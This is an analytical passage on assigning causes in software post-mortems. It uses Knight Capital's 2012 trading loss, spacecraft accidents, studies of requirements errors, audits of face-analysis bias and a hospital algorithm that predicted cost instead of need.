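| Factor corrected, with nothing else changed | Probable result on 1 August |
|---|---|
| Restate the trading objective | No change |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | No unwanted trades |
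| Give the new programme a flag of its own | Power Peg stays dormant |
| Delete Power Peg when Knight stops using it in 2003 | The flag has no old code to start |
| Retest Power Peg in 2005 and repair its counter | Power Peg runs but stops when each order is full |
| Leave the seven healthy servers alone during the emergency | A smaller loss |
| Stop trading automatically at a capital limit | A much smaller loss |

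The missed server, the reused flag, the leftover code and the disconnected counter each pass the test, because the harm would not have happened without all four. An investigator who corrected any one of them would have seen the harm disappear and could have wrongly concluded that it was the only cause. In the invented care programme, either of the two faults was enough to cause the harm, so the test could wrongly clear both. All four faults at Knight are software bugs in the sense used here, which covers configuration and deployment as well as code, so the classification holds even though no single bug explains the event.

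Routine changes have activated dormant faults at other firms. In April 2013, the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened more than three hours late because of what it called an internal "software bug". It later reported that preparations for longer trading hours had "exposed and triggered a design flaw" in its messaging system, according to the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014). An investigator who looked only at the latest change would find the trigger but could miss the older flaw.

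### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's staff had to diagnose the problem while it was happening, and they got it wrong. The firm relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to stop the unwanted orders, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. More customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

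The staff may well have blamed the new code because the trouble began on the morning it was first used. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software emergency and often a good one. Here it was the opposite of the repair Knight needed, because the server causing the trouble was the one without the new code. Someone could have correctly concluded that the new deployment had caused a software bug and still have made things worse.

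All eight servers had carried Power Peg for years without incident because nobody sent them orders with its flag set. On 1 August, flagged orders kept arriving, so removing the new code would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped those orders or cleared their flags.

Once the fault had spread, installing the new code on the eighth server would no longer have been enough to stop the unwanted trades. The missed server was still a but-for cause of everything that followed, because without it the staff would have had no emergency to respond to. But as a failure develops, fixing what started it may no longer end it, and people working on a live incident need to know what will end it now. The removal was also a contributing cause, though the SEC did not quantify how much it added to the loss.

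Staff already had some evidence for a better diagnosis. If they had compared the servers' output, they would probably have seen seven behaving normally and one sending a stream of orders. The unread e-mails contained the name of the feature responsible, but the SEC found that nobody used them to diagnose the problem even after the market opened. Knight had retired the feature nine years earlier, so the name might have meant little to some recipients, but anyone who knew its history had reason to ask why it was appearing.

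The monitoring screens were less helpful. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. It held trades from several sources, including any that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Disconnecting SMARS would have limited the loss before anyone had found the cause, and the team could then have compared the servers without SMARS sending more orders.

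### The loss of October 2011

Knight had lost money to unwanted automated trading before. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster-recovery drill. When trading began on Monday morning, its lead market-making desk, which quotes prices at which it will buy and sell particular shares, was still automatically generating quotes from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

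The firm limited the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade went through, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. These were sensible responses to what had happened on that desk, but none of them applied to SMARS.

According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why. It also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Overall, the SEC found that Knight reacted narrowly to earlier incidents, making changes designed to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight did not add its market-making desk to the written description of its risk controls until July 2012, after the desk had made further erroneous trades in the preceding months.

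The two losses had different causes. In 2011, people left the wrong data in a working system. In 2012, a server received the right data but had the wrong code on it. An investigator who sorted the losses by cause would recommend a different repair for each, and both repairs would be correct but incomplete. Both times, the firm had too few safeguards between its trading systems and the market, and a limit on the orders leaving the firm would have helped in either case. Investigators can therefore identify a cause accurately and still recommend too little if they consider only how to prevent that cause from recurring.

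### The controls that Knight lacked

The SEC brought its case under the market access rule, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. When the SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, it named erroneous orders caused by computer malfunction or human error as a risk. It adopted the rule that November in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and the first compliance date was 14 July 2011.

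Four missing controls matter most to the events of 1 August, and the SEC held all of them against the firm.

| Missing control | What Knight had | The duty that the SEC found breached |
|---|---|---|
| A second person to check each installation | No written installation procedures for SMARS, although other groups at Knight had them | To maintain adequate risk controls in general |
| A comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | To block erroneous and duplicate orders |
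| An automatic stop at a capital limit for the whole firm | A monitoring screen that people had to watch | To block orders that exceed preset capital limits |
| Clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | No procedures for responding to incidents | To maintain adequate risk controls in general |

Knight had some protection at the router, but not against this failure. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the best market price, but it did not apply to orders like the 212, which had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. It would also have allowed any number of duplicate orders at reasonable prices.

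The capital limits were weaker still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than three thousand times the limit. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had gone through. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Someone had to remember each account's limit and notice when a position exceeded it. Yet Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

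Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. The SEC found that they had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. This verified the controls but did not validate them, because nobody asked whether more were needed or what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Some of the violations the SEC charged did not cause the loss. Knight's chief executive had signed an annual certificate saying that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, though it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Correcting the certificate alone would not have prevented any of the trades. Knight also broke the rules on short selling (the sale of shares that the seller does not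 own), but that violation was a result of the runaway orders. An investigator who copies a regulator's list of violations into a post-mortem can therefore mistake consequences and paperwork errors for causes.

The SEC's conclusion that Knight "willfully" violated these rules could also be mistaken for a finding of misuse. In American securities law, a violation is willful if the person knew what they were doing, even if they did not know it broke a rule. The SEC did not find that anyone at Knight intended the trades.

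The market access rule explicitly required brokers to block duplicate orders and enforce capital limits, and Knight had no adequate control for either at the point where SMARS sent orders to the market. Knight's lawyers might fairly have objected, however, that the rule does not mention second technicians or old code. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay* observed that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, and that brokers could learn from the case how broadly the agency read it. Some of the findings, including those on retesting unused code and reviewing installations, resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had only recently proposed.

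### Is "a technician's mistake" an adequate finding?

A technician missed a server, and Knight would not have lost the money otherwise. That is inadequate as the finding of a post-mortem, partly because the loss also depended on the reused flag, the leftover code and the disconnected counter. An investigator who names only the technician has chosen one of four but-for causes, and needs a better reason than that the technician acted last or was the easiest person to identify.

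Knight had no written procedure for installing SMARS, so the technician who missed one of the eight servers had no checklist to follow. If he had been given one and had ticked all eight servers after updating seven, his conduct would explain much of the failure.

The finding also doesn't lead to much of a fix. To use invented figures, suppose that a careful technician misses any given server once in a hundred times. The chance of missing at least one of eight is then 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7% per installation. Replacing the technician with someone equally careful would leave that chance unchanged, but adding a second person who catches nine out of ten such mistakes would cut it to about 0.8%. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the event.

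Even a double-check would sometimes fail. At a public SEC discussion of trading technology two months after Knight's loss, Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, said that "we cannot build an unsinkable ship and cannot build unfailable software", as the SEC later recorded. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke of its enforcement division said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned. If SMARS malfunctioned, it would go on trading until somebody worked out what was wrong.

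A better finding is that Knight left a defective feature on its live servers, reused the flag that activated it, and installed the replacement without a check. Knight also had no automatic way to stop the resulting orders, and its staff, who had no instructions to disconnect the router, spread the fault while trying to repair it. The unwanted trades therefore began as a nearly pure software failure, but the size of the loss also depended on the missing controls and on what people did that morning. Whether the missing controls were a flaw in the router's requirements is a separate dispute.

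### The rules since 2012

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its order routers, its capital limits, its plans for responding to incidents, and how it developed and installed software. The review was to cover much more than the repairs of October 2011 had.

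The SEC acted against Knight under existing rules, but it was already working on a new one. In March 2013, it proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), partly in response to Knight's failure and to technical problems with the stock-market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS, according to Mondaq. The regulation, adopted in late 2014, requires the organisations it covers to have adequate policies for the capacity, integrity and security of their systems, to report material changes every quarter, and to notify the SEC of failures. They must also have qualified, objective people review their systems at least once a year.

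A review of that kind could have exposed Knight's lack of written installation procedures, since it has to assess how an organisation develops software as well as whether its controls work. But although Knight's failure helped to prompt the regulation, the rules generally left out firms like Knight. They mainly cover exchanges, clearing agencies (which complete trades after buyers and sellers agree them) and large alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers outside the exchanges. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* explains that the rules apply to brokers only if they operate one of those large systems or act as certain exchanges' own routing brokers. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told her staff to develop recommendations for extending the regulation.

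Almost a decade later, in April 2023, the SEC proposed amendments that would have extended the coverage to a broader range of important market participants, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). It withdrew this proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025 (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). In its withdrawal notice, which covers several subjects and is titled *Regulation Best Execution* (2025), the SEC stated that it did not intend to issue final rules on these proposals and would have to issue a new proposal if it later decided to act. The definitions in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *§ 242.1000 Definitions*, still do not include brokers in general.

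The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (April 2014) gives brokers more specific guidance on the market access rule, though it expresses only the staff's views and does not bind anyone. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, has also issued guidance on supervising automated trading and now requires the people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists both measures and describes firms that base the chief executive's annual certificate on periodic tests of their financial controls. Exchanges also have "kill switches" for cutting off a firm's orders, so they can stop a broker's faulty system while the broker's staff are still looking for the fault. White counted these switches among the improvements to the market in remarks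 recorded in SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*.

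## Is every software failure at bottom a misstated requirement?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, has argued since the 1980s that most accidents involving software come from errors in its requirements. In her view, the software usually does what its designers specified, but the specification is unsafe. If she is right, bugs like Knight's are the exception, and investigators who start with the code will often be looking in the wrong place. Some engineers go further and suspect a missing requirement behind every software failure, which would mean every post-mortem reaches the same diagnosis.

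### Five spacecraft accidents

Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents from the late 1990s. She found that in most of them the components met their specifications but together produced disastrous behaviour.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander fits her description best. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and the flight software had to switch off the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of landing so that the craft would not tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not describe this, so the programmers made no allowance for it. In the most likely account, the software treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

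The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight in June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its guidance computers ran software reused from Ariane 4, including a function that served no purpose after take-off. On the new rocket, this function encountered a value it could not handle. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault in one computer, so they made the affected computer shut down and leave the work to its backup. But the backup processed the same value, and both computers shut down as designed. Fixing that calculation might have saved the flight, but another unexpected value could still have shut down both computers.

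Two of Leveson's other cases look more like bugs. Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low because a file in the ground software held thruster data in English units instead of metric. A Titan rocket left a Milstar communications satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer entered a constant incorrectly, which made the guidance software treat the rocket's roll rate as zero. Nobody appears to have specified English units or the wrong constant. The SOHO solar observatory, which lost contact with Earth for four months in 1998, is a mixed case, since its operators made errors while changing the software, carrying out manoeuvres and recovering from an emergency mode.

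Leveson also writes that software is pure design, so all software errors are design errors. In that sense the wrong constant is a design error too. But this follows from her definition of design and is not evidence of how often programmers depart from a specification.

Her evidence about organisations is stronger. On the day of the Milstar launch, the software reported a zero roll rate while the rocket stood on the pad, although it should have sensed the Earth's rotation. Nobody had the job of checking. Engineers at the launch site had reported problems with the software, but nobody seemed to take them seriously, and the investigators could not find anyone in charge of the whole process that produced the software. These findings explain why a bug reached the launch pad, but they don't show that the bug was a misstated requirement.

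### How many failures come from requirements?

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied the safety-related errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She asked "why" three times about each error. The first answer was the fault in the program, the second was the human error that led to the fault, and the third was the weakness in the development process that made the human error likely. She sorted the program faults into four categories:

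- **Behavioural faults:** the software performed a function but did not follow the functional requirements. These made up 52% of the errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- **Operating faults:** the software left out a required operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable.
- **Conditional faults:** a condition or limit had the wrong value. Of all the faults of this kind, 73% were safety-related.
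- **Interface faults:** the software interacted incorrectly with another part of the system.

About half of the errors therefore departed from the requirements, which makes them software bugs in the sense used here. But Lutz found that the main human error behind behavioural, operating and conditional faults was developers' failure to recognise or understand the requirements. So an error that counts as a bug can also count as a requirements problem when its underlying cause is considered.

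A developer can also misunderstand a correct requirement. Lutz found that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements. In many of the others, a requirement probably existed, but somebody misread it or never learned of it. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, such as software developers and systems engineers. Her results support the view that safety-related errors commonly involve trouble with requirements, but not that the written requirement is usually wrong.

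In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. She attributed 22 (40%) to an "absence of code", a category that includes missing requirements, and only ten (18%) to programming errors in the traditional sense. In a separate classification by origin, she traced 58% of the incidents to the code or its logic, 16% to stored data, 15% to unexpected sensor readings and 11% to commands.

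Prokop's 40% depends on her judgment of whether adding code could have averted each incident, and she acknowledges that these judgments are subjective and rely on hindsight. Of Leveson's five accidents, she lists only Mars Polar Lander and SOHO under missing code. She classes Ariane 5 as a programming error, in which the program converted a number into a format too small to hold it and had no protection against the overflow. But protecting the conversion would presumably have meant adding code, so she could have listed Ariane 5 under missing code too.

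Peter Ladkin, who analysed the same explosion in 1998, called it a requirements error. The programmers had written the code to Ariane 4's requirements, which limited the range of the number. Nobody carried that limit over into the requirements for Ariane 5, although other Ariane 5 requirements showed that the rocket would exceed it. Ladkin, Leveson and Prokop agree on the main events but disagree about how to classify the failure.

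Johnson, a computer scientist at Glasgow, and Holloway, a NASA researcher, reply to this line of argument in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*. They compare counts from surveys by the UK's Health and Safety Executive and by two software specialists, Otto Vinter and Boris Beizer. The table shows these counts beside those from the two NASA studies.

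| Study | Items counted | Share attributed to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Incidents in industrial process control | 40% |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects | 24% |
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports from US government projects | 8% |
| Lutz | 209 safety-related errors found in testing | Missing requirements in nearly half of the errors in recognising requirements |
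| Prokop | 55 incidents | 40%, counting all missing code |

Vinter based his study on Beizer's work but attributed three times the share of reports to requirements. Johnson and Holloway doubt that requirements were so much better in the US government projects Beizer covered. They attribute the difference to the categories. Vinter sorted his reports into nine broad ones, while Beizer used several dozen, so an analyst could more often file a report under something more specific than "requirements".

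Vinter's 24% also covers several kinds of problem. Almost half of those reports concerned misunderstandings, typically a disagreement about what a requirement meant, and 27% concerned requirements that had changed. Missing constraints accounted for 19%, which is less than 5% of all the bug reports he studied, so the 24% figure is much higher than the share that involved something left out of a specification.

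Verification probably explains some of the remaining difference, because it catches many departures from the requirements before release but few omissions from them. Missing requirements should therefore cause a larger share of the failures in use than of the bugs reported during development. This would fit the surveys, where the figures are higher for incidents than for bug reports, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to prove it.

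### An engine failure with several diagnoses

Johnson and Holloway argue that investigators often can't distinguish a requirements failure from a fault elsewhere in development. Their example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine minutes after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

An electronic controller with two redundant channels regulated the engine's fuel. In channel A, the designers had filled unused memory with binary ones. Some of these changed to zeros, so the memory failed an automatic check and the channel shut down. Channel B shut down because solder joints on its circuit board had cracked, probably from repeated heating and cooling. With both channels out, the controller cut power to the fuel valve, which sprang shut.

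The memory fault could be a requirements failure, because the programmers made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which their software would run. It could equally be a fault in the detailed design, since engineers do not normally decide how to fill unused memory when they write requirements. Or the choice of how to fill it may have violated a requirement to withstand such memory errors, in which case the engineers who tested the design should have caught it.

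The but-for test identifies both the memory fault and the cracked joints as causes of the first engine failure, because either channel could have kept the engine running. The test does not show which stage of development produced the memory fault. An investigator who concentrated on the software would also have missed a danger in the hardware. Twenty days later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, and inspectors found cracked joints on both channels of that engine's controller. A different memory pattern alone would probably not have prevented the second failure.

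The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, improved the fault warnings and modified the circuit boards, while the airline and the regulator introduced more frequent checks of the fault codes. None of them recommended changing how engineers write requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may have missed an opportunity or sensibly preferred to make existing aircraft safe first.

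### The regress

When a system fails, the engineers may have captured the relevant requirement and then designed, coded or tested the system badly. Johnson and Holloway object most strongly to the reasoning, tempting in hindsight, that somebody must have failed to capture a requirement because the engineers would have prevented the failure if they had known about the problem.

The same reasoning can turn any bug into a missing requirement. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign where the specification calls for a minus. A critic can say that the project lacked a requirement to test that calculation. If that requirement existed and the tester skipped the test, the critic can say that the project lacked a requirement to check the tester's work. The critic can always propose another requirement, so no failure would count as a bug.

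Prokop gives the example of a group of F-22 fighters that lost navigation and communication in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. She asks whether the software should have been required to handle the crossing, or whether a more realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many such failures.

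The argument also works in reverse, because a broad enough requirement turns every omission into a bug. If the only requirement is that the software "shall be safe", any accident violates the specification. Mars Polar Lander comes close to this. According to Leveson, its software had to protect against a premature touchdown signal, but the requirements did not describe the false signals from the lander's legs. A programmer could blame the incomplete requirements, and the person who wrote them could blame the program for not meeting them.

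The but-for test cannot end the regress, because adding the proposed requirement would often have prevented the harm too. Correcting each factor no further than necessary, as a court would, helps a little. Changing the plus to a minus prevents the harm by itself, but a requirement to test the calculation prevents it only if someone also writes the test, runs it and acts on the result. That is a reason to call the wrong sign the bug and the missing test a missed chance to catch it.

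### Where should an investigator stop?

One possible rule is to judge a system only against the documents that existed when it was built. Under this rule, the plus sign is clearly a software bug, because the specification called for a minus. The rule also prevents anyone from adding a convenient requirement after the accident.

Judging a program against its documents works badly when the documents are thin. If a supplier writes only "rank the patients", almost nothing the program does can count as a bug. Documents can also conflict with each other, as they arguably did on Mars Polar Lander. In that case, the investigator can report that the detailed requirements omitted something the general one covered, and that the programmers followed the detailed ones. This locates the gap more precisely than "bug" or "bad requirement" does, and gives the project a reason to check how it turns general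 requirements into detailed ones.

Under a rule based on the knowledge of the time, an omission from the documents counts as a fault only if the people responsible knew about the danger or could have discovered it with reasonable effort. Engineers knew about the false signals from the lander's legs, so leaving them out was a fault. On Ladkin's account, the same is true of Ariane 5, because the project's own documents already contained the information about the new rocket's flight.

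Prokop judged that nine of her 55 incidents arose from things nobody could reasonably have known, and all nine are among the 22 with missing code. Under this rule, that leaves 13 incidents, or about 24%, in which someone could have been expected to supply the missing code. This figure is debatable because the nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the software responded to faulty sensor readings, and a faulty sensor seems like something an aircraft designer should plan for.

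What people could have known also changes while a system is in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) point out in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for complex systems after deployment. A gap that was excusable at launch may not be after the first near miss. The investigator therefore has to ask what people knew both when they designed the system and when they last had a chance to change it.

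Knight's router had no limit on the orders it could send, although the market access rule had required brokers to have such controls for more than a year. Judged by the documents and knowledge of the time, the missing limit was a specification failure, while the old code on the eighth server was still a bug.

Another rule is to trace the causes back until the investigator reaches someone who could have acted differently. This suits a post-mortem that has to recommend changes, but it does not give a single answer. After the engine failure in Australia, the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator could all act. The choice can also favour whoever makes it. Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, observes that the event chosen as the "root cause" is often familiar, politically acceptable, or the first that somebody knows how to fix.

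She describes the official report on a 1994 friendly-fire incident over Iraq in which a helicopter was shot down. The report's chain of events included the pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the area. An independent account later explained that the commander had exempted helicopters from that rule because of a different safety concern. The pilots were following orders, but a reader who traced the cause no further than the radio frequency would have blamed them.

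The documents and what people knew at the time are the better guides to what kind of failure occurred. When deciding what to recommend, an investigator should separately establish who could have acted at every level of the organisation.

### Leveson's alternative

Leveson would rather abandon the search for a root cause. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures to enforce *safety constraints*. A safety constraint is a condition that a system must maintain to stay safe, such as keeping the power off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. The investigator identifies the violated constraint, then asks how the software, operators, managers and regulators each controlled it and why their control was inadequate.

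For Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was that the software had to control the craft's speed of descent, and it failed because it mistook sensor noise for a landing. The investigator would then ask why the engineers' knowledge of that noise did not reach the programmers, and why reviews and tests did not reveal the problem. The official report on the loss found that cost and schedule pressure had led the project to cut too many corners. An investigation that stopped at one missing requirement could have left that pressure in place for the next mission.

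The model also explains how a reliable component can be unsafe. Leveson defines reliability as meeting a specification over time and under given conditions, whereas safety depends on how a component interacts with the rest of the system. Guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5, yet an investigator who examined only the software might have found little wrong with it.

But if investigators stop naming causes altogether, they lose information they need for the repair. "Inadequate control" describes the Milstar launch and Mars Polar Lander equally well, but Milstar needed a check on the constants that engineers typed into a file, while Mars Polar Lander needed a requirement to ignore a false signal. Organisations would also find it harder to compare accidents, since nearly all would belong to the same category.

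Responsibility is harder to establish too. Leveson considers blame a legal or moral concept, not an engineering one, and warns that investigators who look for it tend to stop too early. This is a good reason to separate the engineering inquiry from the lawsuit. But people wrongly refused help by a hospital or benefits office still need to know whether an official chose the rule or a contractor miscoded it, because the answer affects whom they can hold to account.

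Leveson is right that there is often no objective way to single out one cause as the root, but investigators can still use the but-for test to separate many of the factors that made a difference from those that did not. She praises the investigators of the 1986 Challenger disaster, who used a chain of events to identify the physical cause and then looked elsewhere for the reasons behind it. In a software post-mortem, investigators can likewise first establish where the system departed from its specification, or the specification from its purpose, and then ask why nobody prevented or noticed it.

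## Was the training data unrepresentative, or was the model told to predict the wrong thing?

Programmers wrote the rules in Knight's router and in Leveson's spacecraft, so investigators could compare each rule with a specification. A model that learns from examples derives its rules from data. When it serves one group of people worse than another, people tend to call either of two faults "biased data". The training data may have included too few people from that group, or the model may have learned to predict the wrong quantity, known as the target variable. Collecting more records can fix the first fault, but it can make the model more unfair if the target is wrong.

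### Face analysis and the missing faces

The best-known example of missing data is commercial software that guesses whether a photographed face is a man's or a woman's. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three such services in the spring of 2017: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from a company based in China.

The existing test sets were poorly suited to the task. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted types one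 to three as lighter and types four to six as darker.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each service got wrong.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces and well over half of the errors. An unbalanced test set would have hidden much of this. If each group's error rate had stayed the same on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, IBM's service would have had an overall error rate of about 5% instead of 12.1%.

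The services learned to label faces as male or female, which was the task their makers advertised, so the target was suitable for that task. Buolamwini and Gebru object that two labels cannot capture gender, and that the companies did not explain whether they meant gender identity or biological sex, but neither objection explains why the errors fell so heavily on one group. The training data is therefore the most likely cause. The audit could not confirm this because it measured the errors from outside, and none of the three companies disclosed what data it had used.

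Buolamwini and Gebru tested one rival explanation, photograph quality. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the services might have made more errors on the African portraits because the pictures were worse. South Africa's portraits had comparable resolution and consistent lighting, and its parliament had both lighter and darker members. Among these 437 people, Microsoft's service misjudged 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the comparison group was small, but the pattern matched the full results.

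Face++ did better on darker men than on any other group and failed on more than a third of darker women. A general shortage of dark-skinned people in its training data, the usual explanation, would not produce that result. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training data. If so, a company that added dark-skinned faces without regard to sex, hairstyle or dress could have missed the kinds of faces its software got wrong.

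### What the follow-up audit showed

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's fell by only about half, from 34.4 to 16.7.

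The portraits were the same both times. The new versions correctly classified faces that the old ones had got wrong, so the photographs must have contained enough information. The follow-up rules out poor image quality as the main cause more firmly than the South African comparison did.

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. It blamed the data, writing that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". But because Microsoft changed the data and the classifier together, it could not tell from the result how much each change contributed. To isolate the effect of better data, it would have had to train the old classifier on the new data and change nothing else.

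The comparison with other companies is also weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested those companies in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. This suggests that public criticism pushed the three audited companies to act, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too.

A company's own figures can differ greatly from an auditor's. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women after its update, while the follow-up audit measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted all of them.

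Later writers have treated the data explanation as established. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the 2018 findings as a failure "rooted in training data imbalance" and in evaluation practices. That is probably right, because the errors were concentrated in groups that were scarce in the field's public datasets, and the errors fell after at least one company added data on those groups. A post-mortem should still record this explanation as an inference.

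### Face recognition since then

Recent tests mostly concern a different task, matching a face against a database of known people, so their error rates are not comparable with those from 2018, though the pattern can be similar. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm that police forces use to search the Police National Database for suspects. At one of the lower settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so almost all of these errors involved women, as with Face++.

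Part of the disparity depended on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports that two faces match. Police chiefs raised the threshold after the laboratory's finding, which reduced both false and correct matches. They lowered it again within the month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The training data stayed the same throughout, so an investigator who looked only for faces missing from it would have overlooked a choice that changed the error rates immediately.

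At least some other systems avoid large gaps. The Home Office has bought a replacement that police can use at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. The laboratory also tested Corsight's live face recognition software and found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. But these tests measure performance, and like the 2018 audit they can reveal a disparity without showing whether data, design or settings caused it.

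### The hospital algorithm

The real hospital algorithm mentioned at the start of this report had a different fault, and its data may have been good. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product that affected millions of patients. Like the program in the invented example with 200 places, the product predicted the cost of care.

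The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had data that outside auditors rarely get: each patient's score, the information used to calculate it, and records of what happened next. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured medical need, these patients should have been about equally ill, whatever their race. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, and laboratory results showed that their illnesses were less well controlled.

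The researchers then made the same comparison for cost and found that Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost roughly the same. The software was predicting cost, as its makers intended, and was fairly accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost.

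As in the invented programme, more billing records would not have corrected this. Complete and accurate bills for equal numbers of Black and white patients would still have shown lower spending on Black patients, and an auditor checking the bills for gaps and errors could have approved them all.

To measure the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

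### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues also ran something close to the but-for test. They trained three new models on the same patients and the same kinds of information, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and the third the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the illness model, a difference that must have come from the change of target.

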